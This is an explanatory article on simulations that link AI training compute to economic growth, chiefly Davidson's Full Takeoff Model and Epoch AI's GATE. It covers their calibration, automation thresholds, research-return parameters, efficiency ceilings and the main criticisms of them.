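# Simulations linking AI compute to economic growth: calibration, sensitivity and criticism

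## How a compute-and-growth simulation works

A compute-and-growth simulation is a computer model of the world economy in which the abilities of artificial intelligence (AI) depend on computing power, and the supply of computing power depends on economic output. Economists and AI researchers use such models to study how fast output might grow as AI takes over human work. World output currently grows by about 3% a year, but in some of the models it grows by an unprecedented 20 to 30% a year or more once AI can do most tasks. Two of the most detailed models are the Full Takeoff Model (FTM), which Tom Davidson (2023) set out in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, and the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, which the research organization Epoch AI presented in *GATE* (2025).

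The models share a feedback loop. Companies and governments spend money on computer chips and research. More chips provide more computing power, and research improves both the chips and the algorithms that run on them. Developers can then train AI systems that do a larger share of the economy's tasks. As AI takes over tasks, output rises, and part of the extra output pays for more chips and research. How much growth speeds up depends on the numbers assigned to each link, such as how much more computing power it takes to automate another tenth of all tasks. Depending on these numbers, growth can speed up enormously or barely change.

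The dramatic case is usually called explosive growth, which *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defined as growth in world output of more than 30% a year. At that rate output doubles in a little over two and a half years, compared with about 23 years at 3%. Some economists call any growth explosive if its rate keeps rising, so a paper can report an "explosion" in which growth takes decades to reach 30%.

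### Why AI changes a growth model

Growth models usually calculate output from capital (machines and buildings), labor and technology. Capital is accumulable, meaning that people can turn today's output into more of it. But if the number of workers stays the same, each addition to capital raises output by less than the one before. Under a common textbook assumption, doubling capital without adding workers raises output by only about 26%.

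Labor used to be accumulable too. In Davidson's account of the past 10,000 years, more output supported more people, more people had more ideas, and those ideas raised output again. Annual growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, then only a few hundred to reach 3%. The demographic transition broke the link between output and population around 1880, as people in richer countries had fewer children as their incomes rose. Output per person in the leading economies has since grown at a fairly steady 2% a year.

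AI that could stand in for workers would restore the link between output and the supply of labor, because a company could buy more AI labor as it buys machines. Doubling both machines and workers doubles output, which can pay for the next doubling. If technology improves in the meantime, output more than doubles and the growth rate rises. Economists call this increasing returns to accumulable inputs.

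Davidson judged explosive growth by 2100 plausible but far from certain. The economists in the most thorough survey Davidson could find were much more skeptical: all of them put 90% probability on output per person growing by less than 5% a year, on average, to 2100. The survey had not prompted them to think about AI, so it is weak evidence of what they would say about this mechanism. A more direct worry is that the mechanism depends on AI replacing people very widely. If some essential tasks still need a person, the economy can multiply its AI workers without multiplying total labor, and growth is limited by how much the people doing those tasks can produce.

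### One turn of the loop

The unit of computing is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. A raw count of FLOP misses progress in algorithms, since a better training method gets the same result from fewer operations. Effective compute corrects for this. Davidson writes it as a product:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars

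Software here is a multiplier. A value of 2 means that algorithms need half the FLOP they needed at the start. For the middle term, Epoch AI offers a convenient benchmark in *GATE*: an Nvidia H100 chip costs about $30,000 and performs around 10^15 FLOP a second, which comes to roughly 10^18 FLOP a year for each dollar. A developer who spends $1 billion on H100s, with software at 1, therefore has about 10^27 effective FLOP to use in a year. (Real data centers get less for the money, because they also need power, cooling, networking and staff.)

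Over time, algorithms in this example become twice as efficient, new chips deliver 25% more FLOP per dollar, and the developer spends four times as much. These numbers are chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. Effective compute rises by a factor of 2 × 1.25 × 4 = 10, to 10^28.

The models tie automation to the logarithm of effective compute, so the natural unit is the order of magnitude (OOM), a factor of ten. In GATE, once compute passes a threshold, each further OOM lets AI do the same additional share of tasks. For example, if that share is 20% of all tasks and AI can already do 20%, a tenfold increase in compute lets it do 40%.

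In Davidson's simplest version of the next step, workers move from the automated tasks to the remaining ones. With 20% of tasks automated, the workforce has only 80% of the tasks to cover and does 1/0.8, or 1.25 times, as much of each as it did before any automation. With 40% automated, it does 1/0.6, or 1.67 times, as much. If AI keeps pace on the automated tasks, going from 20% to 40% automation therefore raises output by a third, say from $100 trillion to $133 trillion. If a constant share of output goes to AI, the budget for chips and research also rises by a third, and the cycle repeats.

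Another tenfold increase in compute would raise AI's share of tasks from 40% to 60% and increase output by half. The next tenfold increase would raise the share from 60% to 80% and double output. Each tenfold increase in compute thus produces a larger percentage gain in output than the one before, which accounts for much of the acceleration in the models.

A budget that is a third larger does not buy another factor of ten. Most of the gain in the example came from quadrupling the spending while output rose by only a third, and AI's share of the economy can't keep rising like that forever. Keeping up the pace also requires faster research. Research does speed up in the FTM, because AI takes over research tasks as well as ordinary ones, and the arithmetic about workers moving into the remaining tasks also applies to researchers.

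Developers need compute to run an AI system as well as to train it, and the amount they can spare for running it determines how many copies can work at once. Epoch AI calculates the number of "digital workers" on a task by dividing the compute available for running it by the compute AI needs to do one person's worth of it. Davidson's milestones also take this compute into account. AI "could readily automate" a task only if there is enough compute to replace everyone doing it, and if organizations would find the switch profitable and could make it within a year of giving it priority.

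### The production function and the research equation

In the example AI merely kept pace with people. AI labor could become far more plentiful than that, so a model needs a rule for how far plenty in some tasks makes up for scarcity in others. The standard choice is a production function with constant elasticity of substitution (CES). For *n* equally important tasks it looks like this:

output = [(T₁^ρ + T₂^ρ + … + Tₙ^ρ) / n]^(1/ρ)

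Each T is the amount of one task that people or machines do, and ρ sets how well the tasks replace one another. Many papers instead give the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ). When σ is below 1 (equivalently, when ρ is negative), the tasks are complements, and more of one is a poor substitute for another. Davidson and Epoch AI both use values in that range.

With two tasks and ρ set to −1, so that σ is 0.5, one unit of each task gives one unit of output. If AI raises the first task to 10 units, output rises only to 1.82, and even an unlimited amount of the first task could not raise it above 2. If the workers whom AI replaced move to the second task and double it, the ceiling rises to 4. After that, more growth has to come from the second task, which has become a weak link. Davidson also reserves a fixed share of tasks for machinery and equipment, which neither people nor AI can replace,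 so without more capital even unlimited AI workers could raise output only by a limited amount.

The other equation describes research. Epoch AI uses this form for software, and the same form with different values for hardware:

growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × R^λ

S is software efficiency, R is spending on research, and θ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ sets how strongly research spending affects progress at a given moment. With λ at 0.5, doubling the spending speeds up progress by only about 41%, perhaps because many teams chase the same ideas. The exponent φ sets how past progress affects future progress. If φ is positive, ideas get harder to find, and with φ at 1 each doubling of efficiency halves the growth that the same budget can produce.

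If φ is positive and the research budget is flat, progress slows down. It continues at a steady rate only if the budget keeps growing. In the long run, each doubling of research input yields λ/φ doublings of efficiency, and this ratio is the research return. Economists call such models semi-endogenous because research inside the model drives growth, but lasting growth needs an input that keeps growing. For most of the past century that input was the number of researchers, but with capable AI it could be compute.

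### From biological anchors to GATE

The split of effective compute into software, prices and spending goes back to a forecast with no growth model. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, asked when a developer could afford to train "transformative" AI. Davidson's 2021 report describes this as AI that drives world output to grow by 20 to 30% a year. Cotra first estimated the training requirement, meaning the effective compute needed to train such AI, by comparison with the human brain and with evolution. According to Epoch AI's summary, the forecast then extrapolated algorithmic progress, the price of computing and developers' willingness to spend until the three together met the requirement. The dates centered on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that the premises held up impressively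 but that the date no longer looks plausible.

Cotra's trends did not respond to AI, so a system that could do a fifth of all work had no effect on how quickly the next one arrived. Davidson's FTM added this feedback by joining Cotra's framework to economists' models of automation; the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives one by Aghion, Jones and Jones as an example. The FTM has three CES production functions, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. At each time step, the program calculates the effective compute in the largest training run, uses that to determine how many tasks AI can do, and then calculates output and research progress. Those results determine the capital and compute for the next step. Epoch AI wrote the code and put the model online, announcing it in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

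In the FTM, spending on chips and research grows at rates Davidson chose in advance. Growth is modest until AI could readily automate a certain share of tasks. The world then "wakes up" to AI's value, and spending grows faster, up to a cap. Davidson calls these assumptions "hacky", and they leave out the incentives of the companies doing the spending. He built the model mainly to estimate takeoff time, the years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate 100%, and its forecast of world output is a by-product.

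GATE replaces the rules with the choices of a "social planner", an imaginary decision-maker that economists use when they don't want to model every market. GATE's first module turns investment into effective compute, the second turns effective compute into automated tasks and digital workers, and the third turns those into output. The planner divides output among consumption, chips, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital, and divides compute between training AI and running it. It chooses the divisions that maximize the value of consumption over all future years, with later consumption counting for less. In the basic version, the planner also knows exactly how much compute full automation will take, so it may invest heavily years before AI earns anything back, while the FTM's investors have to wait for the wake-up.

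The two models also treat research differently. In the FTM, AI does research tasks directly. In GATE, research depends on total spending, as in the equation above, and the model does not count human and AI researchers separately. Automation therefore speeds up research in GATE by making the economy richer and research more worth funding. Epoch AI made this choice for simplicity, and users who expect human researchers to remain a bottleneck can lower λ.

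*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives a condition under which feedback between research fields, and from output back to research, outweighs diminishing returns and makes growth keep accelerating. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) measures how much automation contributed to past American growth and uses the result to simulate the future of an economy with weak links.

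Before any of these models can run, the modeler has to calibrate it, which means choosing its numbers from data, earlier studies or judgment. In GATE, for instance, Epoch AI sets the share of tasks that AI already does so that the model's spending on compute, as a share of world output, matches the actual figure. In a one-at-a-time sensitivity analysis, the modeler moves one number between a low and a high value, keeps the others fixed, and records how much the result changes. In a Monte Carlo analysis, the modeler draws all the uncertain numbers at random from stated ranges and runs the model many times (10,000 for the FTM) to get a spread of results. With either method, the results are what Epoch AI calls conditional forecasts, meaning that they hold if the model's equations and numbers are correct.

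## How much compute it takes to automate work

The FTM and GATE both contain an automation function, which converts the effective compute behind the most advanced AI into the share of tasks that AI can do. Following the roboticist Hans Moravec, Davidson pictures this as a slowly flooding landscape. Each patch of land is a task, its area reflects the task's value to the economy, and the water level is effective compute. AI can do the tasks that are under water. The training requirement is the water level that covers all the land, and the effective FLOP gap is how far the water has to rise from covering a fifth of the land to covering all of it.

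In the FTM, training an AI that can do all cognitive tasks takes 10^36 FLOP (the training requirement), and training one that can do 20% of them takes 10^32 FLOP, a gap of 4 orders of magnitude. A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that happens in the brain. For a plumber, it includes working out why the sink leaks and deciding what to do next, but not turning the wrench. Davidson weights each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. He also makes research tasks slightly easier to automate than the rest, so when AI can do 20% of the economy's tasks, it may already do 40% of the tasks in AI research.

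In *GATE*, Epoch AI writes the function as a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

share of tasks = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log C − log C₀) / (log T − log C₀)

C is effective compute, T is the training requirement, and f₀ is the share of tasks automated at the start, which Epoch AI puts at 10%. The share stays at f₀ until C reaches the threshold C₀. The default for T is 10^36.5 FLOP, in a range from 10^33 to 10^41. Epoch AI sets the gap between C₀ and T as a fraction of the distance from the largest training run at the start of 2025 (5 × 10^25 FLOP) to T. The default fraction is 0.55, though one heading in the paper gives 0.52. That distance is 10.8 OOMs, so the gap is 5.9 OOMs, and each OOM past the threshold automates another 15% of tasks. Davidson measures his gap from 20% automation. Measured that way, GATE's gap is 5.3 OOMs and his is 4, so automation is more gradual in GATE.

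### Where the training requirement comes from

Davidson and Epoch AI both took the compute requirement from Cotra's biological anchors report, but they started from figures that differ by a factor of about 30. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* gives Cotra's median for transformative AI as 10^35 FLOP. Davidson raised this tenfold because AI that can do every cognitive task is probably harder to build. Epoch AI started from 10^36.5 FLOP, which it describes as a rough central estimate from Cotra's report.

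A common estimate is that the human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP a second, or about 10^24 FLOP over the first 30 years of life. Davidson's requirement is a trillion times that. One reason for such high estimates is what Cotra called horizon length, meaning how long an AI has to "think" for each piece of training data. If AI can learn a task only from attempts that last months, every attempt uses months of computation.

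No experiment can check the requirement directly, because it is an estimate of how much computation experts in 2020 would have needed if they had been given an enormous computer and a few years to experiment with it. Cotra's estimate is also in FLOP used with 2020 algorithms, while GATE sets software efficiency to 1 at the start of 2025, and Epoch AI's calibration notes don't convert between them. The studies that Epoch AI cites found that the compute needed for a given result halves every 9 to 16 months, which adds up to between one and two OOMs over five years. So even if Cotra was right, GATE probably starts one to two OOMs too far from its endpoint.

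### The evidence for the gap

Davidson ranks the gap second, after the training requirement, among the inputs that are both very important and very uncertain. He considers eight kinds of evidence and gives each a weight from 1 to 5.

| Evidence | Gap it suggests (OOMs) | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training requirement | At most 12, if the requirement is 10^36 | 5 |
| What AI could not yet do in 2022 | At most about 9 | 3 |
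| Compute needed in different fields | About 5; 8 is plausible | 4 |
| Compute needed to improve within one field | About 5 | 3 |
| Difficulty of automating part of a job | Smaller than otherwise | 4 |
| Human brain size and IQ | 2 to 3 | 3 |
| Animal brain size | About 3 | 2 |
| Horizon length | More than 5 | 2 |

The first two rows only set upper limits on the gap. The largest training run in mid-2022 used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the resulting model could not do 20% of cognitive tasks, so the gap must fit between that figure and 10^36 FLOP. Davidson thought that even a run 300 times larger would fall short, which lowers the limit to 9 orders of magnitude.

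For progress within one field, he compared two of OpenAI's language models. GPT-3 took about 2.5 OOMs more effective compute to train than GPT-2, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size would take AI from 20% of language tasks to all of them. He reduced the resulting 5 OOMs to 4 because developers had since found better ways to scale up. The guess depends on how large the improvement felt to someone who had tried both models, and neither model came close to doing 20% of the work. He had firmer data for Go, where each doubling of training compute added 300 to 700 points to an AI player's rating. About 2,800 points separate an intermediate amateur from the world's best player, so AI could cross that range with 1 to 3 OOMs more training compute. But Go is a single game, and AI has to cross the human range in every kind of work to close the gap.

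To compare fields, Davidson used Lukas Finnveden's extrapolations of language models' test scores, in which the models mastered the easiest test with 4 to 5 OOMs less compute than the hardest. He cut this gap to 3 OOMs, partly to account for better scaling, and then added 2 because jobs vary more than tests do. These adjustments were large guesses, and the resulting 5 OOMs is close to the original figure.

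Davidson's argument from IQ uses studies of brain volume, from which he concluded that a 10% larger brain might add about 4.5 IQ points. If AI models scale in the same way, a tenfold increase in size is worth about 110 points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to one of 155. Training compute grows with roughly the square of model size, so the gap would be 2 orders of magnitude. Davidson calls the extrapolation heroic, and human brains don't differ in size by close to a factor of ten. AI's abilities are also much more uneven than a person's. Even a pocket calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which someone with an IQ of 45 can't do. Comparisons with animals are no clearer, since they suggest a gap of 1 to 2 orders of magnitude for chimpanzees and 4 to 6 for rats.

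Partial automation could make the gap very small. Suppose AI can write a presentation only from a plan that someone has prepared in the right format. If preparing the plan takes as long as writing the presentation, the company gains nothing until AI can do the whole job. If most jobs are like this, AI might go from doing few of them to doing nearly all of them with little extra compute. Davidson gave this consideration a weight of 4 but no number, so he had to choose how far to lower the estimate because of it.

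Horizon length, by contrast, is a reason to expect a larger gap. A horizon of a month is about 5 orders of magnitude longer than one of ten seconds, so if quick tasks make up the first 20% and month-long projects the last few percent, the gap exceeds 5 orders of magnitude. Davidson gave this little weight because he considered the concept of horizon length debatable.

Davidson's overall guess for the gap is 4 OOMs, though he wouldn't be surprised by 1 or 8. The guess falls to 2 or 3 OOMs if the training requirement is 10^30 and rises to 5 or 6 if it is 10^38 or more. In a simple calculation that leaves out AI's own contribution to research, Davidson finds that crossing 4 OOMs takes about eight years and crossing 2 takes two or three, because a developer can cover the first OOM quickly by using a larger share of the world's chips.

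Epoch AI had less evidence for its fraction of 0.55. It cites two forecasts of what AI might automate over the next decade, assumes that compute will grow by 5 orders of magnitude in that time, and therefore puts the threshold at about 10^30.5 FLOP. One of the two forecasts is Davidson's, so *GATE* doesn't independently support a gap of this size.

Epoch AI based its starting figure of 10% of tasks automated on two sources. The first was actual spending on computing, which it matched at the level of the 2000s. The second was a study by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who found a net change of about 10% in the task content of production between 1987 and 2017. Both largely measure ordinary computers and machines. Davidson looked only at AI's market value in 2023 and estimated that AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks. Saying that AI has automated 15%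 of tasks would therefore mean different things in the two models.

### How long the distance takes to cross

GATE starts with a training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, or 10^25.7. Full automation requires 10^36.5 FLOP, which is 10.8 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more. The first 4.9 OOMs automate nothing new. The time to full automation depends on how fast effective compute grows. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or 0.7 OOMs a year. Software efficiency in GATE initially doubles about once a year, which adds 0.3 OOMs a year.

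| Growth of effective compute | Years to the threshold | Years to full automation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 OOMs a year (5 per decade, as in Epoch AI's calibration of the gap) | 9.7 | 21.6 |
| 0.7 OOMs a year (training compute alone) | 7.0 | 15.5 |
| 1 OOM a year (training compute and algorithms) | 4.9 | 10.8 |

If compute grows at these rates from the start of 2025, full automation comes in 2035 at the fastest rate and in 2046 at the slowest. These dates assume constant growth, which the full GATE model does not, so they are not GATE's forecasts.

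The fast rate may be hard to sustain. Epoch AI found that about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 came from longer training runs, and warns that growth could slow after 2027 if this trend ends. If compute then grew a third more slowly in OOMs per year and algorithms kept their pace, the 10.8 years would become about 13. Developers could avoid some of the delay by using more chips. GATE's default settings cap software progress at a factor of 10,000, or 4 OOMs, so at least 6.8 of the 10.8 OOMs have to come from physical computing.

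### What it costs to run AI on a task

In *GATE*, the compute that AI needs to do one person's worth of work rises exponentially with the difficulty of the task, from 10^15 FLOP a year for the easiest to 10^24 for the hardest.

Epoch AI based the low figure on character recognition, one of the first tasks computers took over. An early neural network needed up to about a million FLOP to read one character. At 20 characters a second, that is 6 × 10^14 FLOP a year, which Epoch AI rounds up. The high figure is based on the brain, which performs 10^15 FLOP a second, or 3 × 10^22 a year. Epoch AI raised this by one to two orders of magnitude because the brain is very efficient. It allows for an error of a factor of 100 in the low figure and another factor of 100 in the gap between the two figures. For all other tasks in the economy, Epoch AI drew a straight line between the two figures, with no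 measurements in the middle.

A task halfway along the line takes about 3 × 10^19 FLOP a year, so at 2025 prices about $30 worth of H100 chips could do one person's share of the work. Epoch AI considers 10^28 FLOP a year available for running AI in 2025, which would support some 300 million of these digital workers. For the hardest tasks, each digital worker would need $1 million worth of chips, and the same compute would support only 10,000 of them. By the time AI in the model can do those tasks, chips and algorithms will have improved by several orders of magnitude, but running costs could still limit how many people AI replaces.

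Davidson is less concerned about this. Renting 10^15 FLOP a second cost about $10 an hour when he wrote, so he expected that AI able to do a task would soon do it more cheaply than a person. In his simulations, a shortage of compute for running AI rarely holds back automation. At the same rental price, GATE's hardest tasks would cost about $300 an hour. Recent evidence supports Davidson's view for the easier tasks, but doesn't show what the hardest ones will cost. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that up to nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist if they run on cheap models, and that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology.

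Developers can also use extra running compute to make an AI more capable, by letting it reason for longer or try many answers and pick the best. In GATE's default settings, 2 OOMs of extra running compute substitute for 1 OOM of training compute. A task that requires ten times as much training compute as the largest run so far can therefore still be automated, but it takes 100 times as much running compute. The extra running compute is capped at 5 OOMs, so it can replace at most 2.5 OOMs of training compute.

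### The numbers against 2026

The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of by mid-2026 was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or about 10 times GATE's starting point. Adding two years of algorithmic progress at GATE's rate and the longest thinking time the model allows brings it to about 10^29.8, still short of the threshold of 10^30.6. With GATE's default numbers, AI at the end of 2026 should therefore be able to do the same 10% of tasks as at the start of 2025.

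That is hard to reconcile with what AI now does. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Mathematical research is a tiny part of the economy, so the results could be consistent with 10%. But GATE's function automates tasks strictly in order of difficulty, and few people would have placed mathematical research among the easiest, so either the threshold is too high or the order is wrong.

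With a lower training requirement of 10^33, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, the same calculation implies that AI could do about 28% of tasks by the end of 2026, although some would be very expensive to run. Changing this one number within its stated range therefore changes the result from no new automation in two years to automation of an extra 18% of all work.

Some recent models took surprisingly little compute to train. Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including reinforcement learning (training by trial and error after a model has learned to predict text), and that many used considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) highlighted the figure, and a commenter pointed out that the strongest models could have used more, since Anthropic said only "most". Even so, 10^26 FLOP is only twice the compute of the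 training run that GATE starts from. If models trained with that much compute are near the frontier, better algorithms and training methods account for much of the recent progress.

OpenAI's measurements also suggest that progress has sped up. They track log-perplexity, which is lower when a model better predicts text it has not seen before. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that log-perplexity has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The fall can't be converted directly into OOMs, because that requires knowing how prediction improves with compute at this scale. Still, the steady doubling of software efficiency in the worked example may be too slow for 2026.

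### Can one number stand for AI progress?

Effective compute counts every advance as if it were more computing power. Critics object that a better algorithm may do something that no amount of extra computing would have done, and Epoch AI concedes much of this in *GATE*. Some advances reduce the compute AI needs for tasks it can already do, while others make new tasks possible without saving much compute on the old ones. A single index combines both kinds of advance, so automation could come earlier or later than the model implies.

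Epoch AI's model also leaves out limits on data. Developers may run short of public text, and collecting data for physical work may be slow and expensive. Epoch AI acknowledges that this omission could make its timelines too optimistic. The model doesn't distinguish between manual and cognitive work either, so an endpoint based on comparisons with the brain has to cover manual jobs such as bricklaying as well as office work.

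Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph, whose work Epoch AI cites, found that delays in moving data between chips could also severely limit training runs beyond 10^28 to 10^31 FLOP. Even if software reaches GATE's default limit, a training run at the endpoint would need about 10^32.5 physical FLOP. Using the full allowance for thinking time would reduce this requirement to 10^30, which is still within the range they identified.

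A debate between AI companies in late 2026 produced some of the best evidence of how much a single measure of AI progress can miss. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity as a common measure because he thinks most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied that perplexity does not measure what models learn in reinforcement learning. According to figures from Anthropic, summarized in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 had about the same loss (another form of perplexity) but scored 127 and 142.5 on an index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower.

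Vladimir Ivanov estimated in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that, when perplexity stays fixed, reasoning models that anyone can download gained capability about half as fast as the best such models overall, with a range of 35% to 75%. He was unsure whether the result carries over to the leading companies' private models.

Perplexity is a narrower measure than effective compute, so these findings don't directly refute the modelers. Davidson counts all algorithmic progress as added effective compute, which would include gains from reinforcement learning. GATE allows separately for thinking time. Epoch AI also argues that few factors predict AI progress at scale as well as compute adjusted for algorithms, and that nobody yet understands new capabilities well enough to model them separately.

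The defense works as long as an advance is worth about the same multiple of compute on every task. Reinforcement learning probably helps some tasks much more than others, since it suits problems whose answers a computer can check. If it is worth 3 orders of magnitude of compute in programming and none in managing a hotel, a single amount of effective compute can't describe AI's ability at both. Averaging over tasks may still give a usable forecast of how much work AI can do in total, but the forecast then depends on which tasks improve and how much the economy needs the others.

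## How fast research improves chips and algorithms

Effective compute can rise by ten or more orders of magnitude only if chips and algorithms keep improving. In GATE, the research equation governs both:

growth rate of efficiency = θ × (research input)^λ × (efficiency level)^(−φ)

The efficiency level is FLOP per dollar for hardware and the software multiplier for algorithms. The economist Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995 to describe the productivity of a whole economy. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) surveys ways to fit it to particular technologies.

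A better algorithm immediately makes every installed chip more useful, while a better chip design helps only as companies buy new chips. Golub, an economist who reviewed GATE, praised this distinction as true to the industry and expected the model's treatment of technological progress to become a benchmark.

### Why the ratio of λ to φ matters

Human researchers don't multiply when software improves, but AI researchers do. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many of them. Research input then rises in proportion to efficiency, and the equation simplifies to:

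growth rate of efficiency = θ × (efficiency level)^(λ − φ)

Each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last if the research return, λ/φ, is above 1, and more time if it is below 1. The parameter θ affects only the starting speed.

*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a research note from Forethought, an organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes the same point with a numerical example instead of exponents. At first, 200 units of input yield 20 units of output, and people reinvest a tenth of the output, so input grows by 1%. At the same reinvestment rate, input grows by 2% if 400 units yield 80, and by 4% if 800 yield 320. Output doubles twice each time input doubles, which is a return of 2.

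Before any adjustment for prices, GATE's software values are λ = 0.4 and φ = 0.32. With these values and AI doing the research, each doubling of efficiency would take about 5% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then take about 18.5 years in total if the first took a year, or about 18.5 months if the first took a month. A real technology would reach physical limits first, but the example shows that timing depends both on whether the return is above 1 and on how much faster research becomes when AI takes it over.

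A small difference in φ can change the answer to the first question. If φ were 0.5 instead of 0.32, each doubling would take 7% longer than the last, and software could not sustain an explosion by itself.

### Where the returns come from

Davidson estimated the hardware return from 2006 to 2022 data on graphics processors (GPUs) by dividing the growth rate of FLOP per dollar by the growth rate of cumulative real research spending. He got about 5.2, with a range of 4.3 to 7.1. Erdil and colleagues call this kind of calculation naive and its accuracy rough. It gives the true return only if inputs and efficiency have both settled into steady exponential growth.

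For software, Epoch AI uses 1.25, which it takes from Erdil and colleagues' results in several fields, ranging from about 0.5 to 3. Forethought lists four of Epoch's estimates: 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for training image-recognition systems and 3.5 for problem solvers. The middle of the range is slightly above 1.

Neither ratio reveals λ by itself, so Epoch AI estimated it from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine whose developers have updated it frequently since 2013. Researchers can measure its progress by how much less computation a new version needs to play as well as an old one. *GATE* gives λ as about 0.4 and describes the Stockfish data as by far the best available. However, the estimated return for Stockfish is only about 0.8, so the best data point to a return below 1, which does not support a software explosion. Epoch AI's default combines λ from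 chess with a higher return from a broader set of fields. That may be sensible, because modern AI research has little in common with tuning a chess engine.

Epoch AI then chooses θ to reproduce current progress, which it puts at 27.5% a year for hardware and 70% for software. The equation treats these as continuous rates, so hardware doubles every two and a half years and software every 12 months. Epoch AI says it wants software to double every 16 months and equates this with 70% a year, which is about right only for growth compounded annually. The model therefore starts with software progress about a third faster than the evidence Epoch AI meant to match.

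### Turning money into researchers

The research input in GATE is money, while the Stockfish λ refers to human labor. To convert between them, Epoch AI multiplies λ by 0.35, which lowers it from 0.4 to 0.14. Doubling the research budget then adds only about 27% more labor, so it directly speeds up progress by 10% instead of 32%.

The conversion also changes the research return, because *GATE* calculates φ from the original λ. For hardware, φ is 0.4/5.2, or 0.077, and for software it is 0.4/1.25, or 0.32. Dividing the reduced λ by these values gives a return per dollar of 1.8 for hardware and 0.44 for software. Ignoring the ceilings on efficiency, research spending would have to grow this fast to maintain the initial pace of progress:

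| | Return before the conversion | Spending growth needed | Return after the conversion | Spending growth needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hardware | 5.2 | 5% a year | 1.8 | 16% a year |
| Software | 1.25 | 75% a year | 0.44 | About fivefold a year |

Some discount is reasonable because experienced chip designers and AI researchers are scarce, so when companies compete for them, part of a larger budget goes to higher pay. Erdil and colleagues warn about this problem and add that dividing spending by researchers' wages may not solve it, since the next person hired may be less productive than the average one.

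For hardware, though, the discount probably counts the same effect twice. Davidson measured the return of 5.2 against dollars, so it already reflects any spending that went to higher pay. If the return per dollar were really 1.8, the growth in research spending over those 16 years should have produced only about a third of the progress that occurred. This is less clear if "real dollars" means spending divided by wages, which is how Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, whose data Davidson used, handle research spending elsewhere. Some discount would then make sense, but a cut of nearly two-thirds still looks large because, over decades, more people can train for the work.

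The conversion is easier to defend for software, because researchers usually estimate those returns per person. It becomes less appropriate as AI takes over the research, because a company can add AI systems doing research by buying or renting chips, and the supply of chips can grow much faster than the supply of experienced people.

In its current documentation, Epoch AI enters the returns directly, as 5.2 for hardware and 1.25 for software, and keeps λ at 0.14. This implies much lower values of φ than in the paper, about 0.027 for hardware and 0.11 for software. The discount now weakens the immediate response to a burst of spending but does not change the long-run return. Because this nearly triples the progress that sustained growth in spending eventually produces, a GATE result is hard to interpret without knowing which version produced it.

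Other settings differ within the paper itself:

| Setting | Paper's table | Paper's text | Current documentation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum software efficiency | 10,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Initial software research spending | $5 billion | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| λ for software | 0.0625 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The last two look like mistakes. The paper gets its $10 billion by multiplying 50,000 researchers by $100,000 each, but the product is $5 billion. Its value of θ also works only with $5 billion and a λ of 0.14. The spending error hardly matters, because with λ at 0.14, doubling the starting budget changes later progress by about 10%. Using the wrong λ would matter more, because a hundredfold increase in spending speeds up progress by a factor of 1.9 if λ is 0.14, but only 1.3 if it is 0.0625.

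### The ceilings

In GATE, the limit on software efficiency slows progress long before software reaches it. The slowdown is proportional to the share of the distance to the limit, measured in orders of magnitude, that developers have already covered. If the limit is 10,000 times the starting efficiency, software that has become 100 times as efficient is halfway there, and research produces half the progress it would without a limit. If the limit is 100,000 times the starting efficiency, research at that same point produces 60%.

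Epoch AI offers three arguments about where the software ceiling lies, and their estimates differ by up to a factor of 100 million. A theoretical bound on the size of a neural network suggests that developers could train an image classifier with about 10 orders of magnitude less compute than a leading system used. A comparison between Davidson's training requirement and the computation in a human upbringing suggests room for 12 orders of magnitude of improvement. But algorithms have improved by only about 4 orders of magnitude since 2014, and Epoch AI thinks it more likely than not that they will improve by another 4. It chose this last figure, though the documentation allows anything from a factor of 100 to a factor of a trillion.

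The hardware ceiling has a firmer basis in physics. Epoch AI starts from a limit on how much computation current chip technology can perform per joule, assumes electricity at one cent per kilowatt-hour, and spreads the cost of a chip over ten years. These assumptions allow FLOP per dollar to rise by five orders of magnitude. But the energy limit is for very low-precision arithmetic. Epoch AI's limit for 16-bit numbers is about 17 times lower, which would reduce the possible rise by more than one order of magnitude.

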